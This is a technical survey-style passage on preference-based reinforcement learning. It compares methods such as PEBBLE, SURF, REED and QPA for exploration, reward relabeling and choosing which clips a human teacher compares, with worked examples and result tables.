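A robot lying on its back with its legs in an odd position may be in as new a state as a robot taking its first step. Whether seeking new states helps depends on how the task is built. If every wrong choice in the ten-choice task from the earlier calculations leads to the same dead end, new states exist only along the correct path. An agent that seeks them needs at most four tries at each step, or about 40 runs instead of a million. But if each of the 1,048,576 sequences leads to a different state, even an agent that never repeats a sequence tries only 1,000 of them in 10,000 steps, or about 0.1%.

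Novelty can also distract an agent that has begun to learn the task. In a walker test by Driss and colleagues, agents did best with a diversity weight λ of 0.25 and worse at both λ = 0, where nothing kept them apart, and λ = 1. *SENIOR* (2025) uses the teacher's preferences to guide exploration. On a door-locking task, the states the robot visited converged toward the goal, and on six tasks the full method learned faster than a version without this guidance. But the guidance depends on earlier answers from the teacher, so it can't improve the clips in the first round.

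Another problem with PEBBLE's intrinsic reward is that two states may be far apart numerically without differing in any way that matters. If joint speeds vary by 10 radians per second and body height by 0.3 meters, standing up changes the distance between states only from 10 to 10.004. Unless someone rescales the measurements, the agent can earn far more intrinsic reward by flailing than by standing up.

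This problem is worse with images. In a black 84 × 84 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, moving a white 10 × 10 pixel block to a non-overlapping position changes 200 pixels by 1, a distance of √200, or about 14. Brightening the black background by 0.2 gives a distance of about 17, so a change in lighting counts for more than moving the object. Several of the exploration methods that Liang and colleagues review therefore measure distances between the outputs of an encoder, a network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, so what counts as new depends on the encoder.

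UBP2 doesn't depend on distances between states, but its results with images were mixed too. Nabail and colleagues tested it with a pretrained encoder on two tasks. It beat the methods without a planner on the walker but lost to one of them on the cheetah.

### A pool without the needed skill

A varied set of clips may still lack the skill that the task requires, and the teacher can't prefer a behavior that no clip shows. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops. They used PEBBLE's exploration reward before asking for labels, then trained on 1,000 comparisons, but the agents often got no further than half a flip.

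The simulated-teacher results suggest that labels weren't the main obstacle. Over three runs, Preference PPO averaged a return of 239, and the best preference-based method reached 382. An agent trained directly on the hand-written reward averaged 432, but its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 191. Merk and colleagues attribute this variation to the difficulty of exploring acrobatic maneuvers.

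They also tried a bonus for disagreement between reward models, similar to RUNE's. Adding it lowered the average return from 281 to 154, but the return rose to 382 when the algorithm also reset the least accurate reward model before each update. With three runs and such large spreads, the drop to 154 could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that the bonus alone gets an agent past the half-flip.

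### What exploration costs

The usual reply to these objections is that exploration uses environment steps rather than human time, so it can waste steps and still be worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues describe an agent's interactions with its environment as "often radically cheaper than human interaction", and their Atari prices support this. If $25 pays for 50 million steps, the 10,000 steps in PEBBLE's exploration phase cost half a cent, while one comparison costs about 0.7 cents. If steps cost ten times as much, saving about seven labels would cover the cost of exploration.

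The argument holds when a fast, accurate simulator exists and a short exploration phase is enough, but neither is guaranteed. Zhan and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of exploratory runs grows with the square of the number of states, so a harder task may need far more than 10,000 steps.

On a physical robot, steps take real time and can break things. Merk and colleagues control their drone at 50 actions a second, so 10,000 steps would take only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. But the unfamiliar states include crashes, and someone has to pick the robot up after each one. Their full training took 30 million steps, which would be about a week of nonstop flying. They trained in a simulator and then flew the finished policies on a real drone without further training.

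Steps can also use up the teacher's time when training alternates with labeling. In one run with a human teacher, one of the researchers viewed 1,064 comparisons to give 1,000 usable answers, and the whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes. At five to seven seconds each, the comparisons took only an hour and a half to two hours. If the teacher stayed for the rest, they spent most of the session waiting for the agent to train. Exploring before the first question avoids that wait because the teacher doesn't have to be present.

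## Simulated-teacher experiments on relabeling and reusing old experience

When PEBBLE's exploration phase ends, the replay buffer holds 10,000 transitions whose stored rewards measure only novelty. The teacher then starts answering, and the reward model changes after every batch of answers. An off-policy algorithm can learn from the old experience only if the stored rewards are updated to match the current reward model. Other methods also try to get more out of each label, or train the reward model on clips that no teacher has compared.

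### How old rewards mislead the agent

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC learn a Q-function, a network that estimates the return from taking an action in a given state and acting well afterward. In its simplest form, training moves each estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the stored reward and s′ is the next state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the buffer holds four transitions. The agent stored the first three when the reward model had been trained only on clips of a robot on the floor and rewarded vigorous movement. It stored the fourth after new answers from the teacher had corrected the reward model.

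| Transition | Stored reward | Reward under the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, thrash → lying | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lying, push up → standing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Standing, step → standing | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lying, thrash → lying (newer) | 0 | 0 |

With the stored rewards, stepping forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so pushing up is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The two thrashing entries have different rewards, so the network learns their average of 0.25 per step, which makes thrashing forever worth 2.5. The agent keeps thrashing, although the current reward model assigns thrashing zero reward.

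With the current rewards in all four rows, stepping is worth 6 and pushing up is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. Thrashing is worth 4.95, because the agent wastes one step and then pushes up. Pushing up right away is now worth more than thrashing, so the agent gets to its feet.

In a large buffer, stale rewards can last for the whole run. For example, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists a buffer of a million transitions and a million training steps.

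### Relabeling step by step

For the four-legged robot with 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE works as follows:

1. Every 20,000 steps, it sends the teacher 70 pairs of clips.
2. It trains its three reward models on all the answers so far.
3. It runs every state and action in the buffer through the updated model and overwrites the stored reward. This also replaces the novelty rewards from the exploration phase.
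4. The agent resumes training, and each new transition gets the current model's reward as it enters the buffer.

The 1,400 comparisons take 20 sessions, and the last session relabels about 400,000 transitions. All 20 sessions need about 4.2 million reward calculations in total. PEBBLE trains on batches of 1,024 transitions, so at one batch per environment step it processes about 410 million transitions over the same period. Relabeling adds about 1% to that number.

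Relabeling corrects the rewards but leaves the Q-function's old estimates in place. In the example, after one round of updates with the new rewards, the estimate for thrashing is still higher than the estimate for pushing up (2.25 against 1.9). Pushing up has the higher estimate only after the second round. A real network needs many more updates, so the agent may act on outdated values for a while after each session.

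When Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE in stages on this robot, they added relabeling before exploratory pretraining, so the substantial gain from relabeling doesn't depend on that pretraining. But they reported the results only as learning curves for one robot and one label budget, so we can't tell from them how many labels relabeling saves.

Ibarz and colleagues had already solved the same problem in 2018, in their study of Atari agents that start from human demonstrations. Their buffer stored no rewards, and the reward model computed them for each batch the agent drew for training. This gives the agent the same rewards as relabeling the buffer, so the two methods differ only in how much computation they need. The Atari agent drew 32 transitions every four steps, which required at least 400 million reward calculations over 50 million steps. Relabeling a buffer of a million transitions after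 each of the 500 training iterations would have required nearly 500 million. PEBBLE draws much larger batches more often, while its buffer stays fairly small, so relabeling takes about one-hundredth of the computation needed to recompute the rewards for every batch. PEBBLE's main contributions were to test the effect of relabeling separately and to make the experience from label-free exploration usable for learning the task.

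Relabeling saves environment steps directly, because old transitions stay useful after the reward model changes. It adds no information about the teacher's preferences, so any saving in labels is indirect. PEBBLE queries the teacher on a fixed schedule of environment steps, so an agent that learns more from each 20,000 steps behaves better by the next session, and the teacher's labels then cover more relevant states. If the agent instead trained until it stopped improving before each session, much of this saving in labels would probably disappear.

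### Labels for clips that nobody compared

A run with 100 comparisons leaves almost all of the agent's experience unlabeled. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extends PEBBLE by letting the reward model label some of it. The algorithm draws random pairs of clips from the buffer, and the reward model predicts which clip the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the algorithm treats the prediction as an answer, called a pseudo-label, and trains the reward model on it alongside the teacher's real answers.

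The threshold is 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% confidence requires a difference of 4.6 in total reward between two clips. Over a clip of 50 steps, that is less than 0.1 per step on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward model can therefore be very confident when the predicted rewards differ by a small amount at every step.

SURF also gets more training data from each real answer by cropping. It takes two clips of 60 steps, cuts a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each, and assumes that the teacher's preference still holds. The two stretches have the same length but can start at different points, so one answer can produce 1,441 different training pairs. These pairs overlap heavily and add far less information than 1,441 answers would, but they make the reward model less likely to rely on the exact start and end of a clip. Cropping can make a correct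 label wrong. If the teacher rejected a clip because the robot fell in the last five steps, a crop may leave out the fall but still be labeled as the worse clip.

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on nine tasks, with five runs each and budgets of 100 to 10,000 error-free answers. SURF did better on all nine. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF with 400 comparisons matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with the same budget did much worse.

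They also point out that PEBBLE originally needed 2,500 comparisons for this task, about six times as many. That ratio is misleading because the original PEBBLE clips were only 10 steps long. The teacher judged 50,000 steps in total, about the same as the 48,000 in 400 pairs of 60-step clips. The comparison at equal budgets is better evidence because PEBBLE's clips there had 50 steps.

On a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. The gain was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 hurt performance. Raising the number of unlabeled pairs per labeled pair in a training batch from four to seven also hurt it slightly, which Park and colleagues attribute to the reward model overfitting to the unlabeled data.

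### When pseudo-labels repeat early errors

Pseudo-labels come from the reward model, so they contain no new information from the teacher. They help if the reward model is roughly right but inconsistent across similar clips, and they reinforce its mistakes if it is wrong.

The risk is greatest at the start. In SURF's runs with 100 comparisons, the first session provides ten answers, and the algorithm then draws 1,000 unlabeled pairs. Suppose all ten comparisons show a robot on the floor, and the preferred clips happen to have more arm movement. The reward model may then predict with high confidence that flailing is preferred to standing still, and train on hundreds of pseudo-labels that repeat this error.

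The teacher's answers can correct this because a pseudo-label has only a weak effect on the reward model. At 99% confidence, the slope of a pseudo-label's loss is only 0.01, while a teacher's answer that contradicts the prediction has a slope of 0.99. SURF also recomputes its pseudo-labels at every training step, so they change as soon as the reward model does. But the teacher may never see the relevant pair. SURF selects pairs on which its three reward models disagree, so it is less likely to select a pair if pseudo-labels push all three toward the same wrong prediction.

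Park and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Their agents explored for 10,000 steps before the first question, so the first clips didn't come from a random policy, and their teacher made no mistakes. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues later ran SURF with both error-free and imperfect simulated teachers. The imperfect ones gave wrong answers 10% of the time, chose with some randomness, or called close pairs a tie. With the error-free teacher, SURF scored 0.55 on average and PEBBLE 0.46, where 1 means performing as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Averaged over all the teachers, SURF scored 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53. The gap would be expected to shrink if pseudo-labels spread the teacher's errors, but the two averages probably cover different tasks and budgets,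 since PEBBLE's score is higher in the second.

Ibarz and colleagues had already tried semi-supervised learning, which trains on labeled and unlabeled data together. They used a leading technique from image recognition, but it did little to improve label efficiency and made training less stable. They weren't sure whether the technique was a poor fit for Atari images or whether semi-supervised methods are a poor fit for reward learning in general, perhaps because a small change in the image can change the reward abruptly.

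That explanation could account for SURF's better results. Semi-supervised methods assume that similar inputs have similar labels. A walking robot's reward changes gradually with its speed and posture, whereas in Pong a difference of a few pixels determines whether the ball hits the paddle. Images alone don't seem to be the obstacle, because SURF also worked with camera images. On a walking task with 200 comparisons, it performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues also used a different technique and far more labels, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

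### Checking the reward through the Q-function

A reward model can fit every answer and still be hard for the agent to learn from. In *Meta-Reward-Net*, Liu, Bai and colleagues therefore also judge the reward model by the Q-function it produces. They predict the teacher's preferences by putting the Q-function's estimates for the first step of each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the clips' total rewards.

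Suppose the teacher preferred clip 1, but the Q-function gives its first step 3.0 and the first step of clip 2 3.5. The predicted chance of the teacher's actual choice is only 38%. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It copies the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards.
2. It measures how well the copy predicts the teacher's answers.
3. It works backward through that training step to find which changes in the rewards would have made the copy predict better, and adjusts the reward model accordingly.
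4. It trains the real Q-function and the policy on the adjusted rewards.

The reward model still learns from the answers in the usual way, so each answer helps train both the scores of individual steps and the long-term values that the agent acts on.

Liu and colleagues compared Meta-Reward-Net with PEBBLE, using an error-free teacher and ten runs per task. The budget was 100 comparisons on four of the nine tasks, including walking. It was 700 for the four-legged robot and 1,000 to 10,000 for the harder robot-arm tasks. Meta-Reward-Net learned better policies than PEBBLE with these budgets. When they varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 comparisons on two tasks, its advantage shrank as the budget grew.

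The evidence for their explanation is weaker. They expected the method to produce a more accurate Q-function, and its mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.10 on the walking task and from 0.52 to 0.48 on the door-opening task. But both improvements are smaller than the standard deviation of PEBBLE's error across runs.

Another concern is that the Q-function estimates the return if the current policy takes over after the first step, whereas the teacher judged what happened in the clip, which may come from a much older policy. A clip can start well and end in a fall that the current policy would avoid. Metcalf and colleagues raise the related concern that the policy could bias the reward used to evaluate it.

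### Limiting overconfidence

SEER, the method of Bai and colleagues, addresses two kinds of overconfidence, one of which is in the reward model. If the teacher prefers clip 1, the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' scores grows, so training pushes the model to exaggerate every difference. Label smoothing replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.94, where the predicted probability that clip 1 is preferred is 95%, and it rises if the gap grows further.

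Smoothing differs slightly from the assumption in the Atari studies that 10% of answers are random. Smoothing pulls the two clips' scores back together if they move too far apart, even when one clip really is far better, while the random-answer assumption only limits the penalty for a surprising answer. Too much smoothing hurt performance in SEER's tests, and harder tasks did better with less. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues likewise concluded that the effects of design choices varied with the task setup, so a smoothing value that works on one task may not work on another.

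SEER also reduces overestimation in the Q-function. Suppose the agent has tried two actions in some state, worth 1.0 and 1.2, and the network's estimate for an untried action is 3.0. The ordinary update takes the maximum, 3.0, and uses it to estimate the values of earlier states. SEER keeps a second, conservative estimate that takes the maximum only over actions in the buffer, which here is 1.2. With continuous actions, it uses a smooth approximation of this rule. A penalty then keeps the policy close to the one derived from the conservative estimate. This penalty has the same form as the KL penalty for language models, but its reference comes from the agent's own experience instead of a pretrained model.

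This can both help and hurt an agent that starts from random behavior. Bai and colleagues prove that the conservative estimate never exceeds the true optimal value and equals it if the agent has tried every action in every state. With poor coverage, the estimate may be far too low for actions the agent needs to discover, and the penalty then discourages the agent from trying them. SEER relies on PEBBLE's exploration phase to make the first experience varied enough.

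Bai and colleagues gave SEER and its competitors 100 to 4,000 error-free answers per robot task and 300 or 1,000 for puzzle games and construction tasks, with five runs each. On the running cheetah, SEER reached 96% of the best performance with 100 comparisons, and it beat PEBBLE on most tasks. Two details make the size of the gain hard to interpret:

- On the robot tasks, SEER uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm (TD3) from PEBBLE's SAC, which could explain some of the difference. Tests with and without the policy penalty do suggest that the penalty itself helps.
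- On one construction task, SEER passed PEBBLE's average performance with 30% of the samples, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence that it needs less feedback. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 comparisons there, so this mainly shows a saving in environment steps.

SEER was also tested with real human labels, but only for learning from recorded behavior. It averaged 58.7 points on maze tasks, against 49.4 for the best earlier preference-based method, and scored slightly below the best of those earlier methods on robot-arm tasks. Learning from recordings of fairly capable behavior avoids the problem of starting with random behavior, so these results don't show how SEER would work with people teaching an untrained agent.

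### Learning from transitions that need no labels

REED, a method by Metcalf and colleagues, uses unlabeled experience without guessing the teacher's answers. The reward model first learns to turn each state and action into a list of numbers, called a representation, by predicting the representation of the next state for every transition in the buffer. A single linear layer then learns from the teacher's answers how to turn the representation into a reward.

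If two different combinations of joint torques both tip the robot forward, they get similar representations because they lead to similar next states. The teacher's answer about one therefore also changes the score of the other. The exploration phase also helps because the reward model learns from its transitions how the body moves before the teacher has answered anything.

The prediction task has two versions. The distillation version trains the network to make the predicted and actual representations of the next state point in the same direction. A network can do this perfectly by giving every state the same representation, which is then useless for judging behavior. This happened on the robot-arm tasks, where consecutive observations are nearly identical. The contrastive version requires the network to pick out the real next state from a batch of other states, which it can't do if every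 state has the same representation.

Metcalf and colleagues compared both versions with PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, using an error-free teacher and ten runs. Scores are averaged over all of training and measured relative to an agent trained on the true reward, so agents that learn faster score higher.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net |
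|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Four-legged robot | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
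| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Sweep an object into place | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Sweep an object into place | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

With 50 comparisons, REED's gains on the walker and the cheetah are far too large to be due to chance. Metcalf and colleagues say REED matches existing methods with a tenth of the labels. For PEBBLE, the table supports this claim on the four-legged robot, where REED with distillation scored 0.65 with 50 comparisons and PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. On the other two robots, REED with 50 comparisons narrowed the gap to PEBBLE with 500 but still scored lower.

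Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether a different extra training task would help as much as REED's. With camera images and 50 comparisons, training the walker's reward model on altered copies of the images barely changed PEBBLE's score, from 5.5% to 5.6% of the true-reward agent's. REED did better in every such test, which suggests that its benefit comes from predicting movement. But they warn that if the agent learns slowly and keeps repeating itself, the representation overfits to the few transitions in the buffer.

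The table is also an independent test of the older methods, which do less well in it than in their own papers. SURF beat PEBBLE on all three walking and running robots with 50 comparisons, but on the cheetah with 500 it scored 0.56 against PEBBLE's 0.86. Liu and colleagues had also found that SURF's return was almost the same as PEBBLE's on these three robots. Meta-Reward-Net was the best method on the four-legged robot with 50 comparisons but barely beat PEBBLE on the cheetah. RUNE, which explores where its reward models' predictions differ, averaged the same as PEBBLE over the ten rows.

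Researchers usually run competing methods with their published settings and have more reason to tune their own, so each paper probably overstates its advantage. Several methods beat PEBBLE with very few labels, in more than one laboratory's experiments, which makes those gains more credible than the gains with many labels. These few-label gains are mostly limited to walking and running tasks. On the sweeping task, no method scored above 0.25 with 2,500 comparisons, which would take a person two to five hours to answer.

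## Simulated-teacher experiments on choosing which clips to compare

After 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent's recordings contain about 95,000 overlapping clips of 50 steps, which can form 4.5 billion pairs. A teacher can compare perhaps 700 of those pairs in an hour. Most methods use a rule to choose them, on the assumption that one well-chosen pair is as informative as several random ones. In experiments, these rules have helped less often than this suggests.

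### The selection rules

The simplest rule, uniform sampling, picks pairs at random. Most other rules start with a random batch of candidate pairs and keep those that score highest on some measure. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates for every pair they showed to the teacher. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and used ensemble disagreement as the measure, keeping the pairs for which the models' predictions of the teacher's choice varied most.

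Entropy sampling, the default in PEBBLE, picks the pairs of clips whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50. Coverage sampling joins all the states in each pair into one vector and picks pairs so that every candidate's vector is fairly close to that of a chosen pair. It doesn't use the predicted preferences. Hybrid rules first keep the most uncertain candidates and then pick a varied set from them.

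Variety matters because the algorithm usually picks all of a session's questions before it gets any answers, and the ten most uncertain pairs may be ten versions of the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, also select questions in batches, so generating them takes little time.

The table gives four measures for three pairs of clips. Each row starts with three reward models' predicted probabilities that the teacher prefers clip 1.

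| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

The first two pairs have the same average prediction, so entropy can't distinguish them. All three models predict 50% for the first pair, so the teacher's answer can't show which model is right. Their predictions differ for the second pair, so the answer is evidence for one model over another. The last column uses Houlsby and colleagues' formula, with each model equally likely to be right. For the second pair, it gives 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3 = 0.35 bits.

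Disagreement and expected information gain usually favor the same pairs, but not always. Suppose three models predict the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a standard deviation of 0.16 and an expected gain of 0.08 bits. Predictions of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2 have a smaller standard deviation, 0.09, but a larger expected gain, 0.11 bits, because the teacher choosing the first clip would almost rule out the two models that gave it a probability of 0.001.

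### Removing volume without learning anything

The "volume removed" column comes from robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) give every candidate reward function a weight. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. It chooses the question that should remove the most total weight.

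Suppose the three models in the table each start with a weight of 1. If the teacher compares the first pair, either answer cuts every weight to 0.5, so the models' relative likelihoods don't change. If the teacher instead compares the second pair and picks clip 1, the weights fall to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This also removes half the total weight, but it makes the third model nine times as likely as the first.

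In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that showing the same clip twice is an optimal solution under volume removal. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search tends to stop at other, suboptimal solutions. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library of these rules, also notes that volume removal often produces very similar clips.

Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty of the person answering. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 random reward functions. Information gain led to faster learning on all four. The simulated teachers also made fewer errors than with volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions. In a study with real people, 15 participants used simulations and 12 watched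 a physical robot. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions easier.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping when the information expected from even the best remaining question no longer justifies asking it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that the gain per question tends to fall as the reward becomes better known, so stopping becomes more likely as training goes on.

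These tasks were easier than learning to walk from scratch, because the reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen and random actions were enough to produce 500,000 useful candidate pairs. With a neural reward model, an algorithm can only approximate the information gain. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) approximates it using predictions from an ensemble, or from one network with some of its units switched off at random.

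### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

To compare such rules on harder tasks, Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around six simulated teachers. Five of them each have one human weakness.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random according to the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
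| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The Stoc teacher errs mostly on close pairs, while the Mistake teacher errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. The Myopic teacher weights each step 0.9 times as much as the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the total weight.

For the Skip and Equal teachers, the threshold is one-tenth of the current agent's average reward per clip. If the agent averages 400 points per 1,000-step episode, it averages 20 per 50-step clip, so the Equal teacher calls a tie when two clips' totals differ by less than 2.

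The benchmark has two walking tasks, Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 500, 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons per walking task, always in ten sessions, and 10,000 or 20,000 per robot-arm task. They ran each setting ten times and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, so a single lucky or failed run has little effect.

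PEBBLE beat Preference PPO on most tasks, and both often did poorly with the two teachers that give wrong answers, Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, which SEER later used to limit overconfidence, barely helped with the Mistake teacher in a test on Walker.

On Quadruped, agents learned more from the Skip and Equal teachers than from the Oracle. This is probably because the Oracle always prefers one clip, even when the two differ only slightly, so the reward model learns to give different scores to clips it should score alike.

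### Where uncertainty helped and where it didn't

Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules on Quadruped with 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons: uniform, disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two hybrids. Disagreement and entropy did best. The rules that used coverage were no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. One possible reason is that distances between long lists of joint angles and speeds are a poor measure of how different two comparisons are.

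The Equal teacher called more ties when an uncertainty rule picked the pairs, but the agents still earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues think uncertain pairs carry more information. Ties can also help, for example by correcting a reward model that gave clip 1 a 90% chance of being preferred.

The experiments also varied the number of questions per session. One schedule had twice as many questions at the start and fewer later, and another did the reverse. On most tasks, neither did much better than asking the same number in every session.

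B-Pref's evidence for uncertainty rules is limited because it comes from a single robot, Quadruped. In the earlier PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues also found that disagreement and entropy beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but they saw no extra gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. So the best evidence for these rules comes from one robot and largely one research group.

The older results are less encouraging. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement "a crude approximation" and report that it hurt performance on some tasks. On Atari, Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than uniform sampling and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

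One weakness is that the ensemble is small. If predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from three of them has a standard error as large as the variance itself, so keeping the top tenth of the candidates selects partly on noise. Three models trained on much the same answers may also make the same mistake. Driss and colleagues' reward models were very similar, which suggests this can happen.

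A deeper problem is that uncertainty is only a proxy for how much a question would improve the agent. Lee and colleagues write that the ideal question would maximize the expected value of information, meaning the improvement in the agent after it trains on the updated reward model. Calculating this exactly would require working out how the agent would behave after retraining on each possible answer to every candidate question, which is far more work than asking the teacher.

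### Questions about behavior the agent has left behind

A question can improve the reward model without improving the agent. Suppose a robot has learned to stand and now has to learn to step. Its recordings still contain many clips of it lying on its back or its side, and the reward models' predictions of which position is better may differ widely. The teacher's answer would reduce that difference, but it would do little to help the robot learn to step, because the robot no longer lies down. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such questions explain why clever selection rules often do barely better than random selection.

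The first experiment shows the effect in a simple task, in which a point has to cross a square to reach a corner. The teacher answered eight comparisons of five-step clips, one per session. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based selection usually picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. When the algorithm instead picked randomly from recent clips, the agent learned much better.

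The paper's method, QPA, applies this rule to PEBBLE by drawing questions from only the last 10 episodes in most tasks, instead of the last 100. An algorithm that picks clips uniformly from 100 episodes has only a 1% chance of drawing both clips in a pair from the latest 10.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with a short proof. If the reward model's average error is ε on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and the Q-function adds an average error of α, then the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

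$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε + α, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's errors elsewhere. However, the bound covers only the evaluation of the current policy. To improve, the agent has to compare that policy with others that may visit different states.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes that an algorithm should distinguish between two possible rewards only if they would lead to meaningfully different behavior, instead of trying to reduce all uncertainty about the reward.

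The table gives average final returns from Hu and colleagues' experiments, with an error-free teacher and five runs per setting.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
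| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

On Walker, QPA with 60 comparisons did better than PEBBLE with 150. Choosing recent clips accounts for only part of this gain, because QPA also takes half of each training batch from recent experience and cuts 20 shorter pairs out of every pair the teacher compares. When Hu and colleagues added only the recent-clips rule to PEBBLE, performance still improved considerably on three walking and running tasks. On the humanoid, every method failed with 5,000 comparisons, which shows how little the rule can do when there are too few labels.

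They also tried taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, in case it held better behavior than the agent's latest clips, but performance fell. Drawing from too few episodes can also hurt, because the clips become too similar. On the three robot-arm tasks, QPA used the last 30 or 60 episodes instead of 10, and its success rates were only 5 to 7 percentage points above PEBBLE's.

This misalignment doesn't explain all of the earlier failures. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods don't have it, because their clips always come from the current policy. Yet Christiano and colleagues' agents were on-policy, and choosing clips by disagreement still hurt them on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues' agents learned off-policy, but their algorithm took each new set of questions from the latest round of training, and disagreement didn't help there either. Old clips may explain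 why disagreement does badly in PEBBLE, but something else, perhaps poor uncertainty estimates, must have limited it in 2017 and 2018.

### Clips that move in different directions

*SENIOR* (2025) selects clips by what the robot does in them, without using the reward model's predictions. In its robot-arm tasks, a random pair of clips often shows an arm that hardly moves or almost the same movement twice.

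The rule has two steps:

1. It estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each clip. A hand that stays in one place produces a high density, and a hand that travels produces a low one. The rule keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement.
2. It finds the main axis of movement in each clip and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two axes, which is 1 for parallel movements and 0 for movements at right angles. It sends the teacher the pairs with the lowest values.

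The second step may be flawed because an axis has no inherent direction. Unless the program assigns one consistently, two clips of the same movement could get a cosine of −1 and look like opposites.

SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It divides the density of hand positions in the clips the teacher has compared by their density in the agent's experience, and gives a bonus where this ratio is high. If a region around a door lock accounts for 20% of the hand positions in the compared clips and 5% of those in the agent's experience, the ratio is 4. The bonus draws the agent toward places that matter to the teacher and that the agent has rarely visited. The algorithm rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of the bonus over time.

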